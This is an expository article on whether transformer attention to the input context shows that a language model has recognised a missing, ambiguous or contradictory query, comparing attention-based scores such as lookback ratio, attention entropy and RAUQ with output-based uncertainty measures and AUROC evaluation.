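# Whether attention to the input context shows that a language model has recognised an underspecified query

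## Underspecified queries, attention, and what counts as recognition

A large language model answers a question by generating text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and this procedure includes no prior check that the question has a single answer. Many questions don't have one, for example because the user leaves out a figure, writes a pronoun that could refer to two things, or pastes in two documents that disagree. The model's output may show signs of the problem, for instance in the probabilities it assigns to its words. Its internal computation may also show signs, particularly in its attention weights, which determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier token while processing the current one. Researchers can examine both. The question is whether attention to the supplied text shows that the model recognised the problem, and whether it shows this better than the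 output does.

### One problem in four versions

| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A depot runs two vans. The morning van takes 40 crates and the evening van takes 64. The morning van left three quarters full. How many crates did it carry? | 30 |
| Missing information | A depot runs two vans. The evening van takes 64 crates. The morning van left three quarters full. How many crates did it carry? | None follows |
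| Ambiguous | A depot runs two vans. The morning van takes 40 crates and the evening van takes 64. It left three quarters full. How many crates did it carry? | 30 or 48 |
| Contradictory | A depot runs two vans. The morning van takes 40 crates according to the register and 48 according to the plate on its door. The evening van takes 64. The morning van left three quarters full. How many crates did it carry? | 30 or 36 |

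The van example comes from *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026), which has twelve pairs of short prompts for each of several kinds of uncertainty. One prompt in each pair has the defect, and the other resolves it without changing the rest of the problem. *U-Space* uses the vans only for the ambiguous pronoun. Its example of a missing figure is a handling charge that nobody recorded, and its example of conflicting figures is two opening balances for the same account.

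Information is missing when the text lacks a premise on which the answer depends. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) define this formally in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. Let $F(P,Q)$ be the set of answers to question $Q$ that follow logically from the premises $P$. Deleting a premise $P_i$ creates a missing-premise problem if $|F(P,Q)| = 1$ and $|F(P \setminus \{P_i\},Q)| \neq 1$. Deleting the morning van's 40 crates creates such a problem, but deleting the evening van's 64 from the complete version leaves the answer at 30. Deleting a number therefore does not always make a query underspecified. When Fan and colleagues removed one numerical condition from each of several hundred grade-school word problems, they had people discard the ones that remained solvable.

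A query is ambiguous when its words allow more than one reading and the readings lead to different answers. It is contradictory when two of its statements cannot both be true and the answer depends on which one is true. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) take similar definitions from requirements engineering, the part of software development that specifies what a program must do.

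The boundaries are less firm than they appear in the table. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) defines the defects for programming tasks by comparing the set $H$ of programs that satisfy the stated requirements with the set $H^*$ of programs that the user actually wants. A task is ambiguous if $H^*$ is only a part of $H$, and incomplete if adding some unstated requirement would shrink $H$ to $H^*$. Wu and colleagues point out that every incomplete task is therefore also ambiguous. A task is inconsistent if $H$ is empty. Both formalisms give odd results for contradictions. Wu and colleagues count zero solutions, because no program satisfies incompatible requirements. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so $F$ would contain every answer. An ordinary reader of the van problem, though, sees two candidates, 30 and 36.

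*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity from missing information more usefully, by the stage at which the problem arises. A solver first translates the text into variables and constraints, then computes the target variable. Ambiguity arises during translation, as in the ambiguous van problem, which yields two sets of equations, each with a solution. When information is missing, the problem arises during computation. "Janet had some eggs and ate one" translates easily into $y = x_0 - 1$, but the solver cannot compute $y$ without $x_0$.

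Li and colleagues use "underspecified" only for missing information, as do Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* Other papers, including *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), also apply it to ambiguous questions. The broad sense suits a question about attention better, because missing, ambiguous and contradictory information all leave the model without one fixed answer. From here on, a query is underspecified if any of these defects keeps the query and its context from determining a single answer. The context is whatever text the model receives before it answers.

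Dataset labels still call for some caution. Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite clear programming tasks into defective ones, following written rules for each defect, and five reviewers found the intended defect in 93 per cent of the results before corrections. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) adds categories that don't fit neatly into any of the three defects, such as problems with unrealistic quantities and problems with no question.

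### Contradiction in the prompt and conflict with memory

In one prompt, Braun and colleagues mention a tag that gives a kitten's weight as 9 kilograms and ask how much the kitten weighs. The text determines the answer, which looks wrong only to someone who knows what kittens weigh, and a model can have that knowledge only from its training. The query is therefore not underspecified, although it may well make a model less certain.

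Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. It is one of three types of conflict in a classification that *MillStone* (2025) credits to a survey by Xu and colleagues. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model memorised. In an inter-context conflict, parts of the prompt contradict each other. In the third type, the model's own memorised facts are inconsistent, so rephrasing a question changes the answer. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) notes that context-memory conflicts often arise because the prompt contains newer information than the training data.

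Much of the research on conflicts concerns those between the prompt and the model's memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work on "context heads" and "memory heads", parts of the model that promote the answer in the prompt and the memorised answer respectively. Such a result does not carry over to the contradictory van problem, because both 40 and 48 are in the prompt and a mechanism that favours the prompt over memory gives no reason to prefer either. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) also criticises the literature's focus on memory, and supplies 5,781 samples in which the conflict lies inside the context. Its six types of conflict include ambiguity, another sign that the field uses these labels loosely.

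### How a transformer computes attention weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (This "query" has nothing to do with the user's query.) When the head processes token $i$, it takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every token up to and including $i$, divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, and applies a function called softmax:

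$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The result $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, and the sum feeds into token $i$'s vector for the next layer.

Suppose a head is processing "It" in the ambiguous van problem, and the scaled dot products are 2 for "morning", 1 for "evening" and 0 for "takes", ignoring the other tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Equal dot products for the two vans would have given them equal weights. Equal weights wouldn't necessarily be a sign of ambiguity, because a head can also spread its weight evenly for reasons unrelated to pronouns, such as attending to every number or every noun in the passage.

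The weights of a head always sum to 1, so if the prompt lacks the figure that would have attracted the weight, the weight goes to other tokens. In many models a large share goes to the first token regardless of its content, and such a token is called an attention sink. Each token can also attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in the contradictory version the vector for "48" can include information about "40", but not the reverse.

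A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect, because a token with a small value vector adds little to the sum however much weight it receives. And from the second layer on, the vector at each position already includes information from earlier positions. A high weight on "48" in a late layer therefore applies to all the information combined at that position, which may or may not include the fact that "48" conflicts with "40".

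The number of attention heads creates a statistical problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 sets of attention weights for every token. Some of these will differ between any two prompts. Researchers have to condense the weights into a score before they can test it, and they can do this in many ways.

### Uncertainty read from the output

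The rival signals come from what the model writes, or from the probabilities behind it. Before each token the model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and token entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

If the model is about to write the number of crates and gives "30" and "48" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy falls to 0.14 bits.

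Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so it shrinks with length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. It also depends on wording, as Braun and colleagues stress, because the probability is divided among the many sentences that can express the same conclusion.

Semantic entropy deals with the wording problem. A researcher samples several answers to the same query, uses a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Six answers that mean 30 and four that mean 48 give 0.97 bits, however they are worded. Generating repeated answers takes extra compute. The method also detects only disagreement among the samples, so a model that always takes "It" to mean the morning van gets a semantic entropy of zero on a query that is clearly ambiguous.

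The simplest measure is the model's stated confidence. The user asks the model how sure it is, or asks whether its answer is correct and reads off the probability it assigns to "True". This works even on models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. Braun and colleagues cite earlier findings that models tend to overstate their confidence.

### AUROC

Papers in this field mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen underspecified query a higher score than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting one half.

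Suppose a detector scores three underspecified queries at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three complete ones at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each underspecified query with each complete one gives nine pairs. The query at 0.9 scores higher than all three complete ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. The underspecified query therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every underspecified query above every complete one gets 1.

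AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparisons, but it can make a detector look better than it is in practice. If one query in a hundred is underspecified, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 may still raise mostly false alarms. AUROC also doesn't show what the detector picked up. When Braun and colleagues tried to predict wrong answers from Google's Gemma 4, the length of the model's reasoning alone reached 0.70, but this dropped to 0.52 when they compared only reasoning of similar length. Length can also confound the detection of underspecified queries, because the reasoning models that Fan and colleagues tested in 2025 wrote two to four times as many tokens when a premise was missing. On those models, any score that correlates with length will look like a detector of missing premises.

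### Three grades of recognition

"The model recognised the problem" can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one meaning often does not support another.

At the weakest grade, a researcher can decode the problem from the model's internals. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations (its internal vectors) whether the query has a defect. The probe has to work on queries it was not trained on and beat simpler predictors. The van problem with the missing figure is shorter than the complete one, so a probe could separate the two by length even if the model had not recognised that anything was missing. Braun and colleagues guard against some of this with their matched pairs, and they also compare the direction they extract with random directions. An attention score that differs between underspecified and complete queries is also evidence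 of this weakest kind and needs the same controls.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained a "knowledge" probe to predict whether a maths problem was solvable and a second probe to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable in its written reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.84 respectively. A further limitation is that the "knowledge" probe's label is a fact about the problem, which Xiros and colleagues use as a proxy for what the model has registered. Predicting that label shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that any later step of the computation uses it.

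Recognition at the middle grade means that the internal signal influences the answer. A correlation is not enough to show this, since strange wording could produce both an unusual attention pattern and a hesitant reply. The researcher has to change the signal inside the model, leave the prompt as it is, and see whether the answer changes more than it does after an equally large but arbitrary internal change. Braun and colleagues report that pushing the activations along their uncertainty directions made models give hesitant answers even to simple questions. This is causal evidence that the directions can shape behaviour. Showing that the model relies on the signal in ordinary use would take a second experiment that removes the signal on a defective prompt.

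At the strongest grade of recognition, the model's reply states that the query is underspecified. *AbstentionBench* (2025) requires a reply to an underspecified request to ask for clarification or cover several perspectives. A reply to an ambiguous question must acknowledge the ambiguity, and may then answer each reading. Fan and colleagues are stricter, and count a reply as an abstention only if it names the missing premise and then declines to answer or asks for more information.

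How often a model abstains on defective queries means little without knowing how often it abstains on complete ones, because a model that abstained on every query would score perfectly. In tests by Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o, now an old model, abstained on 46.9 per cent of the word problems with a premise removed and on 0.5 per cent of the intact ones. The difference between these rates is the evidence of recognition.

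It also matters when and where the model flags a problem. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Su and Cardie in which models often called an input ambiguous when asked outright, but simply answered it in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues saw reasoning models note a missing premise early in their reasoning and then continue for thousands of tokens. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) requires every reply to carry a status, "solved" or "cannot solve", which avoids the question of which passage to believe. Three recent models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. A final status is probably the fairest test of what a user would learn, though a remark in the reasoning is good evidence that the model registered something.

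Sometimes there is nothing for the model to recognise. Tang and colleagues use the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which was Sterling Holloway in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has learned about only one of the films can give only one answer. Tang and colleagues call the full set of valid answers world ambiguity, and the part of it that a given model can produce model ambiguity. A detector that finds no signal on such a question may be correctly reflecting a gap in what the model has learned. That explanation doesn't apply to the van problem, because the prompt contains everything needed to spot the defect.

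### Unanswerable queries and wrong answers

Many detectors, including many that use attention, come from research on hallucination and are designed to flag wrong answers. But a wrong answer doesn't always mean the query was underspecified, since a model can make a mistake multiplying 40 by three quarters even when the query is complete. A model can also give the expected answer without enough information to justify it. Huang and colleagues tested a model with 30 billion parameters on MediQ, a set of medical cases that the model is supposed to complete by asking questions. They report that it answered roughly 60 to 70 per cent correctly from the incomplete opening description alone. A perfect detector of wrong answers would not flag most of those cases, even though all of them lack information.

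Uncertainty scores can also be lower for ambiguous questions than for errors. On Gemma 3 12B, *Why Don't You Know?* found lower uncertainty for ambiguous questions that the model had answered than for questions that it had answered wrongly. The paper's explanation is that the model settles on one reading and then answers with apparent confidence. If this holds more widely, a threshold tuned to catch errors would let many ambiguous queries through. High scores are hard to interpret too. According to *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026), a high output-level score does not reveal whether the input was ambiguous or the model was making something up.

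*AMBIGQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced AmbigQA, one of two datasets that come up repeatedly in this research. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google, and rewrote the question to match each answer. More than half of the questions in the development and test portions had several answers, often because the question did not specify an event or a person.

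*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) presents SQuAD 2.0, a dataset that pairs questions with paragraphs and includes 53,775 questions that their paragraphs do not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions to look answerable and made sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type.

AmbigQA and SQuAD 2.0 pose opposite difficulties for a study of attention. The second reading of an AmbigQA question is often found on a Wikipedia page outside the prompt, so the prompt contains no text about it for the model to attend to. In SQuAD 2.0 the decoy answer is in the paragraph, and heavy attention to it could be mistaken for attention to evidence. About half of the wrong answers that systems gave to the unanswerable questions were these decoys. SQuAD 2.0's scoring also fails to separate detecting wrong answers from detecting missing information. On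 the unanswerable half of the data, any answer counts as wrong and only abstention counts as right, so both kinds of detector earn credit for the same thing.

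## How attention to the context is turned into a score

On a prompt of 30 tokens, a single attention head produces 465 weights. A detector has to reduce these to one number per query, or at most one per head, and methods differ a lot in which weights they keep. Researchers designed some methods to flag wrong answers and others to rank search results, so their use on underspecified queries needs to be tested separately.

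All of the scores use only the attention weights and leave out the value vectors. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) expresses a head's contribution to the model's internal vector as $W_O V a$, where $W_O$ is a learned matrix, $V$ contains the value vectors and $a$ contains the attention weights.

### Attention mass

The most direct score adds up the weights on a chosen stretch of text. If $Q$ is the set of tokens that do the attending (usually the question) and $G$ is the stretch, the attention mass of one head is

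$$M(Q,G) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in G} a_{ij}$$

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (*Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, 2024) ranked search results by summing the attention from the question to each document over all heads and layers. They assumed that a model processing a question attends more to the documents that help answer it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, 2025) computed this attention separately for each head.

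In the complete van problem, $Q$ would be "How many crates did it carry?" and $G$ could be "40". When the morning van's capacity is missing, no such token exists, so the researcher has to choose something else to measure. The total attention on the context doesn't help before the model starts generating, because all the text it can attend to is context and the total is exactly 1 for every head and every query. The total starts to vary only once the answer begins.

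Mass also grows with the length of $G$. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives a 100-token document twice as much as a 50-token one. Chen and colleagues write that their scoring avoids this bias because each question token's weights sum to 1. That argument works for long questions but not obviously for long documents. The subtraction they apply afterwards probably does more to remove the bias.

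### The lookback ratio

Once the answer is under way, the model divides its attention between the context and its own words. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the two per token. If the context has $N$ tokens and the model has already generated $t-1$, then for each head

$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{tj}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} a_{tj}, \qquad \text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

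Suppose ten context tokens share 0.6 of the attention and five generated tokens share 0.4. The averages per token are 0.06 and 0.08, so the lookback ratio is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.08), or about 0.43. The context gets most of the attention, but the ratio is below one half because a generated token gets more on average than a context token. An even spread over all fifteen tokens would give exactly 0.5.

The lookback ratio is based on the intuition that a model which stops drawing on the passage is more likely to make something up. Its main weakness is that it varies with the length of the output. If a 1,000-token passage receives 0.9 of the attention throughout, the ratio is 0.08 after 10 generated tokens and 0.47 after 100. A one-word answer and a long request for clarification will therefore have different ratios because of their length, whether or not the model has recognised that the query is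 underspecified.

Attention sinks distort the ratio too, because Chuang and colleagues' formula counts them as context. If the first token received 0.5 of the 0.6 attention weight on the context in the example, leaving it out would cut the ratio from 0.43 to 0.12.

### Entropy and divergence from uniform

Attention entropy ignores where the attention goes and measures only how evenly a head spreads it:

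$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log_2 a_{ij}$$

Attention weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 1.36 bits, with 0.36 bits from the large weight and 0.33 from each small one. An even spread over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, instead measures how far the weights are from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Over $T$ tokens this simplifies to

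$$D_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\log_2\frac{a_{ij}}{1/T} = \log_2 T - H_i$$

In the example, the divergence is 2 − 1.36, or about 0.64 bits. For a fixed number of tokens, divergence falls by exactly as much as entropy rises, so switching from one to the other does not improve a detector.

They come apart when prompts differ in length, and deleting a premise changes the length. Counting words as tokens, the complete van problem has 30 and the version with the missing figure has 24. Here is what happens to two imaginary heads whose behaviour doesn't change at all between the two prompts:

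| Head | Measure | 24 words (figure missing) | 30 words (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly over every word | Entropy | 4.58 | 4.91 |
| | Divergence from uniform | 0 | 0 |
| | Entropy divided by $\log_2 T$ | 1 | 1 |
| Puts half on each of two words | Entropy | 1 | 1 |
| | Divergence from uniform | 3.58 | 3.91 |
| | Entropy divided by $\log_2 T$ | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The head that spreads its attention evenly has lower entropy on the defective prompt only because that prompt has fewer words. A researcher who expected missing information to make attention more diffuse would see the opposite. Using divergence from uniform attention instead removes the effect of length for this head, but introduces one for the focused head.

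*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, by default divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens, which has the same problem with the focused head. Its appendix also gives a version that keeps only the $k$ largest weights, rescales them to sum to 1 and takes their entropy. With $k$ set to 2, this would keep each head's score in the table constant, but it would ignore all attention outside the top two weights. A third version uses only the first 256 visible positions, which changes nothing for prompts as short as these.

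van Dijk did check for length. On a set of trivia questions, neither prompt length nor answer length did much to predict which answers were right. This is reassuring for detecting wrong answers. It says little about underspecified queries, because a prompt with a deleted premise is always shorter than the original.

The order of averaging also matters. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, compute each head's entropy and then average over the heads in a layer. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention weights first and computes the entropy of the result. Suppose one head puts all its weight on "morning" and another puts all its weight on "evening". The first procedure gives 0 bits and the second gives 1. Only the second reflects the heads' disagreement, which is arguably what a researcher would look for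 with an ambiguous pronoun. But it gives the same score when each head splits its attention evenly between the two words.

It isn't clear what high entropy means, either. More and Pawar associate spikes in entropy with reasoning that breaks down. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) interprets high entropy as broad integration of the context, which sounds desirable. Van Dijk expects near-uniform attention where the model lacks knowledge, but also expects hallucinations to accompany attention concentrated on misleading tokens. In van Dijk's data, extreme concentration was more common in wrong answers.

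More and Pawar's classifier gave opposite signs to a response's mean entropy and its maximum entropy, with a high maximum predicting failure. The two features probably carry much of the same information, so their individual signs may not mean much. Still, if theory allows either direction, a researcher should choose one before looking at the data.

More and Pawar's main measure is a variant of entropy. They average the entropy within each layer, take the standard deviation across layers, and average that over the generated text. They call this temporal dispersion, although it measures variation across layers at each step, not variation from one step to the next.

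Single tokens may also be the wrong unit. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) studies models that process images and measures attention entropy over the objects in a picture. For text, one could add up the attention weights within each statement and compute the entropy over statements. In the contradictory van problem, this would compare the total attention on the register with that on the plate on the door, and the result would no longer depend on how many tokens each one takes.

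### Attention as a graph

Researchers can also treat tokens as points in a network, with attention weights as the links between them, and summarise the network's shape. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, describe one such method, the Attention Score of Sriramanan and colleagues. It relies on the fact that a token cannot attend to later tokens, which makes the attention matrix $A$ triangular. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so

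$$\log \det A = \sum_{i} \log a_{ii}$$

Dividing by the number of tokens gives the score. Vazhentsev and colleagues call the diagonal entries weights on the previous token, but in the usual layout they are each token's weight on itself. The two descriptions agree if each row is labelled with the token the model is about to produce. Either way, the score uses 30 of the 465 weights in a 30-token prompt and leaves out, for example, the weights from "It" to each of the two vans.

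van Dijk compares results with two methods that use more of the matrix. LapEigvals uses spectral features, meaning eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the network. The standard choice is the graph Laplacian $L = D - A$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the total weight of each token's links. TOHA uses topological features, which describe how the network holds together.

We can see what topology captures by removing every link below a threshold and gradually raising the threshold. In the earlier example, "It" gave a weight of 0.67 to "morning", 0.24 to "evening" and 0.09 to "takes". A threshold of 0.2 leaves "It" linked to both vans, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves it linked only to the morning van. If the two vans had equal weights, both links would disappear at the same threshold.

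These measures are weak because they mostly discard information about which token is which. Renumbering the tokens doesn't change the eigenvalues, so attention split evenly between "40" and "48" can produce the same score as attention split evenly between "takes" and "crates", even though only the first split would be related to the contradiction.

### Classifiers over many heads

Averaging over a thousand heads can cancel out a signal that exists in a few of them. One response is to keep one feature per head and let a classifier weight them. Chuang and colleagues compute the lookback ratio for each of the 1,024 heads of LLaMA 2 7B, average each ratio over a stretch of the answer, and fit a logistic regression:

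$$P(\text{supported by the context}) = \sigma(w^\top \bar{v} + b)$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the list of averaged ratios, $w$ holds one learned coefficient per head, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

The coefficients were positive for some heads and negative for others. In one group of heads, more attention to the context went with a supported answer, and in the other it went with an unsupported one. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the second group keeps the answer consistent with itself, so these heads should attend to the generated text. A detector that used heads from only one group did worse than one that used the same number of heads drawn from both. Less attention to the context is therefore not a sign of an unsupported answer for many individual heads.

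The information was also spread across many attention heads. A detector trained on question answering and tested on summaries reached an AUROC of 0.71 with the ten heads that had the largest coefficients, 0.83 with the top hundred, and 0.85 with all of them. Heads in the middle layers did slightly better than the rest.

van Dijk trains a similar classifier on divergence from uniform, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. No head position was selected in all three of the models tested. This isn't very surprising, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and head 5 in one model has no reason to match head 5 in another.

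A trained classifier's main weakness is that it learns whatever separates the labels. Chuang and colleagues' labels mark unsupported content and van Dijk's mark correct answers, so neither classifier learned to detect underspecified queries. Chuang and colleagues say their method needs roughly 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples, about as many as there are features, so *U-Space* is far too small for training a classifier on the right labels. It has twelve pairs of prompts for each kind of uncertainty, and a classifier with 1,024 coefficients could separate 24 prompts perfectly by chance.

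### Attention combined with token probability

Vazhentsev and colleagues' own method, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), needs no labels. It is based on the observation that, in a few heads, the attention weight on the previous token drops when the model writes a wrong word. Asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "falcon" when the right answer was gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 gave the previous token a fairly high weight throughout the answer, except at "falcon".

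In each layer, RAUQ selects the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then computes a confidence for each generated token $i$ from the token's probability $p_i$, that head's weight, and the confidence of the token before it:

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

The uncertainty for a layer is the average of $-\log c_i$ over the answer, and the final score is the highest value among the middle layers. The recurrence is there because a model that has written something doubtful may then assign high probability to text that builds on it.

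Suppose the first token has probability 0.9, the second has probability 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the value Vazhentsev and colleagues use for base models. If the weight on the preceding token is 0.6, the second token's confidence is 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.59. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence is 0.23.

For models trained to follow instructions, the kind most people use, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.9. The same drop in attention then lowers the confidence only from 0.77 to 0.73. They also replace the probability with an entropy-based confidence for these models, but if token confidence stays steady, attention can still change the result by about a tenth at most.

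RAUQ may detect errors well, but even a strong result wouldn't show that attention to the context carries the signal, because RAUQ's attention term covers only the preceding generated token. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested weights further back and found almost no difference between right and wrong answers beyond the last two tokens. When they dropped the prompt tokens from the Attention Score, it got better at flagging wrong answers. Replacing attention with a gradient-based measure of influence lowered performance by only 0.4 per cent on average.

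*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) keeps the recurrence but includes the context by replacing $a_{i,i-1}$ with the average weight on all input tokens, or on all earlier tokens, both input and generated. The second option mostly measures how much text came before. A head's weights sum to 1, so their average over $n$ tokens is about $1/n$ whatever the head does.

The average over input tokens reflects attention to the context, but its values are tiny. If a 300-token prompt receives 0.6 of the attention, the average is 0.002, so the second term of the recurrence nearly vanishes and every confidence after the first token is close to $\alpha p_i$. The score then reduces to the average negative log probability of the answer plus a term that grows with the answer's length, from 0 for a single token towards 1.6 for a long answer when $\alpha$ is 0.2. Hajji and colleagues find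 this version better suited to answers that contradict or go beyond the context. On long prompts, at least, that advantage needs to be tested against a score that uses only token probability and answer length.

They also try attention rollout, which addresses the fact that later layers work with vectors that already mix several tokens. Rollout averages the heads of each layer into a matrix $\omega^{(\ell)}$, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the results from the first layer upwards:

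$$R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\omega^{(\ell)} + I\right) R^{(\ell-1)}$$

This roughly estimates how much information from each original token can reach a position through any number of steps. It still ignores the value vectors, and averaging across heads hides any signal that depends on only a few heads.

### Before or during the answer

A researcher can measure attention while the model processes the prompt or while it writes the answer. In van Dijk's test on trivia questions, attention during the prompt alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77, and attention during the answer alone with 0.87. van Dijk takes the 0.77 as support for the idea that part of the uncertainty comes from ambiguous prompts or missing context, but question difficulty would explain it at least as well. A question about an obscure person may produce an unusual attention pattern and a wrong answer without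 being ambiguous.

Measuring attention while the model reads the prompt has a big advantage for detecting recognition, because the model hasn't written anything yet. Once it starts answering, its attention weights also depend on the words it has generated. A reply that begins "The morning van's capacity isn't given" will produce different patterns from one that begins "30". A detector could separate the two by the wording of the refusal, which anyone can see in the output. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) includes a baseline that avoids this problem by using only prompt tokens, though it averages the model's hidden vectors rather than using attention weights.

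The choice of attending token matters just as much. A token can attend only to tokens before it, so Chen and colleagues put the question after the documents to let its tokens attend to them. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* that an instruction placed before the documents barely changed the scores, so they moved it next to the question.

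The natural token to read attention from is "It" in the ambiguous van problem and "48" or a later token in the contradictory one. For the problem with the missing figure, the obvious place is the question. A single average over all question tokens may miss some of these effects, but testing every token until one shows a difference is likely to produce differences that don't replicate.

### Averaging or selecting heads

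Vazhentsev and colleagues found a clear difference between right and wrong answers in the selected heads of Llama 3.1 8B, but averaging over all heads mostly hid it. For models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues use just 16 heads, one or two per cent of the total, which were usually better at finding relevant passages than all heads together. Van Dijk, however, removed the 50 most heavily weighted heads from the classifier without making it perform worse. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a few heads can carry enough information even if other heads carry it too.

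There should also be some evidence that a selected head affects the model's output. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their attention to annotated evidence and then switched off the top 5 per cent. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a model that accepts sound and video, this reduced the retrieval of a spoken number from 98.3 per cent to zero. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers left it at 96.9 per cent.

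This way of selecting heads requires evidence in the context, which a query with missing information lacks, so a researcher would have to choose the heads on complete queries and then apply them to incomplete ones. The researcher should also test the heads on queries that were not used to choose them. Otherwise the best of 1,024 heads will look good on the test set by chance, even if none of them carries a signal.

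### Subtracting attention under an uninformative question

Some attention has nothing to do with the question. Chen and colleagues found that punctuation in the documents attracted a lot of it, and a document's position has an effect too. Their remedy is to run the model a second time on the same documents with the question replaced by "N/A", and subtract:

$$S(G) = M(Q,G) - M(\text{N/A},G)$$

Suppose one passage receives 0.30 of the attention under the real question and another receives 0.25. Under "N/A" they receive 0.22 and 0.05. The differences are 0.08 and 0.20, so the second passage now scores higher. Chen and colleagues also drop tokens whose difference is more than two standard deviations below the document's average. The second run adds only about 30 per cent overhead, because the model can reuse its computations for the documents. Wang and colleagues apply the same subtraction to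 each head before they rank the heads.

The control reduces the effect of document position but doesn't remove it. Karypis and colleagues scored the same documents in five different orders on three models and two datasets, and compared the scores using a rank correlation that equals 1 if order makes no difference. The correlation was between 0.18 and 0.29 without the control and between 0.30 and 0.49 with it.

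The subtraction can also remove the signal. In Karypis and colleagues' tests, some prompts contained a long description of the user and what they wanted to find. If that description stays in place when "N/A" replaces the question, the model can still attend to relevant documents in the second run, so the subtraction cancels out that attention. On one such dataset, the ranking quality of Llama 3.1 8B (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.68 without the subtraction to 0.23 with it. Removing the description from the second run as well raised the score to 0.81.

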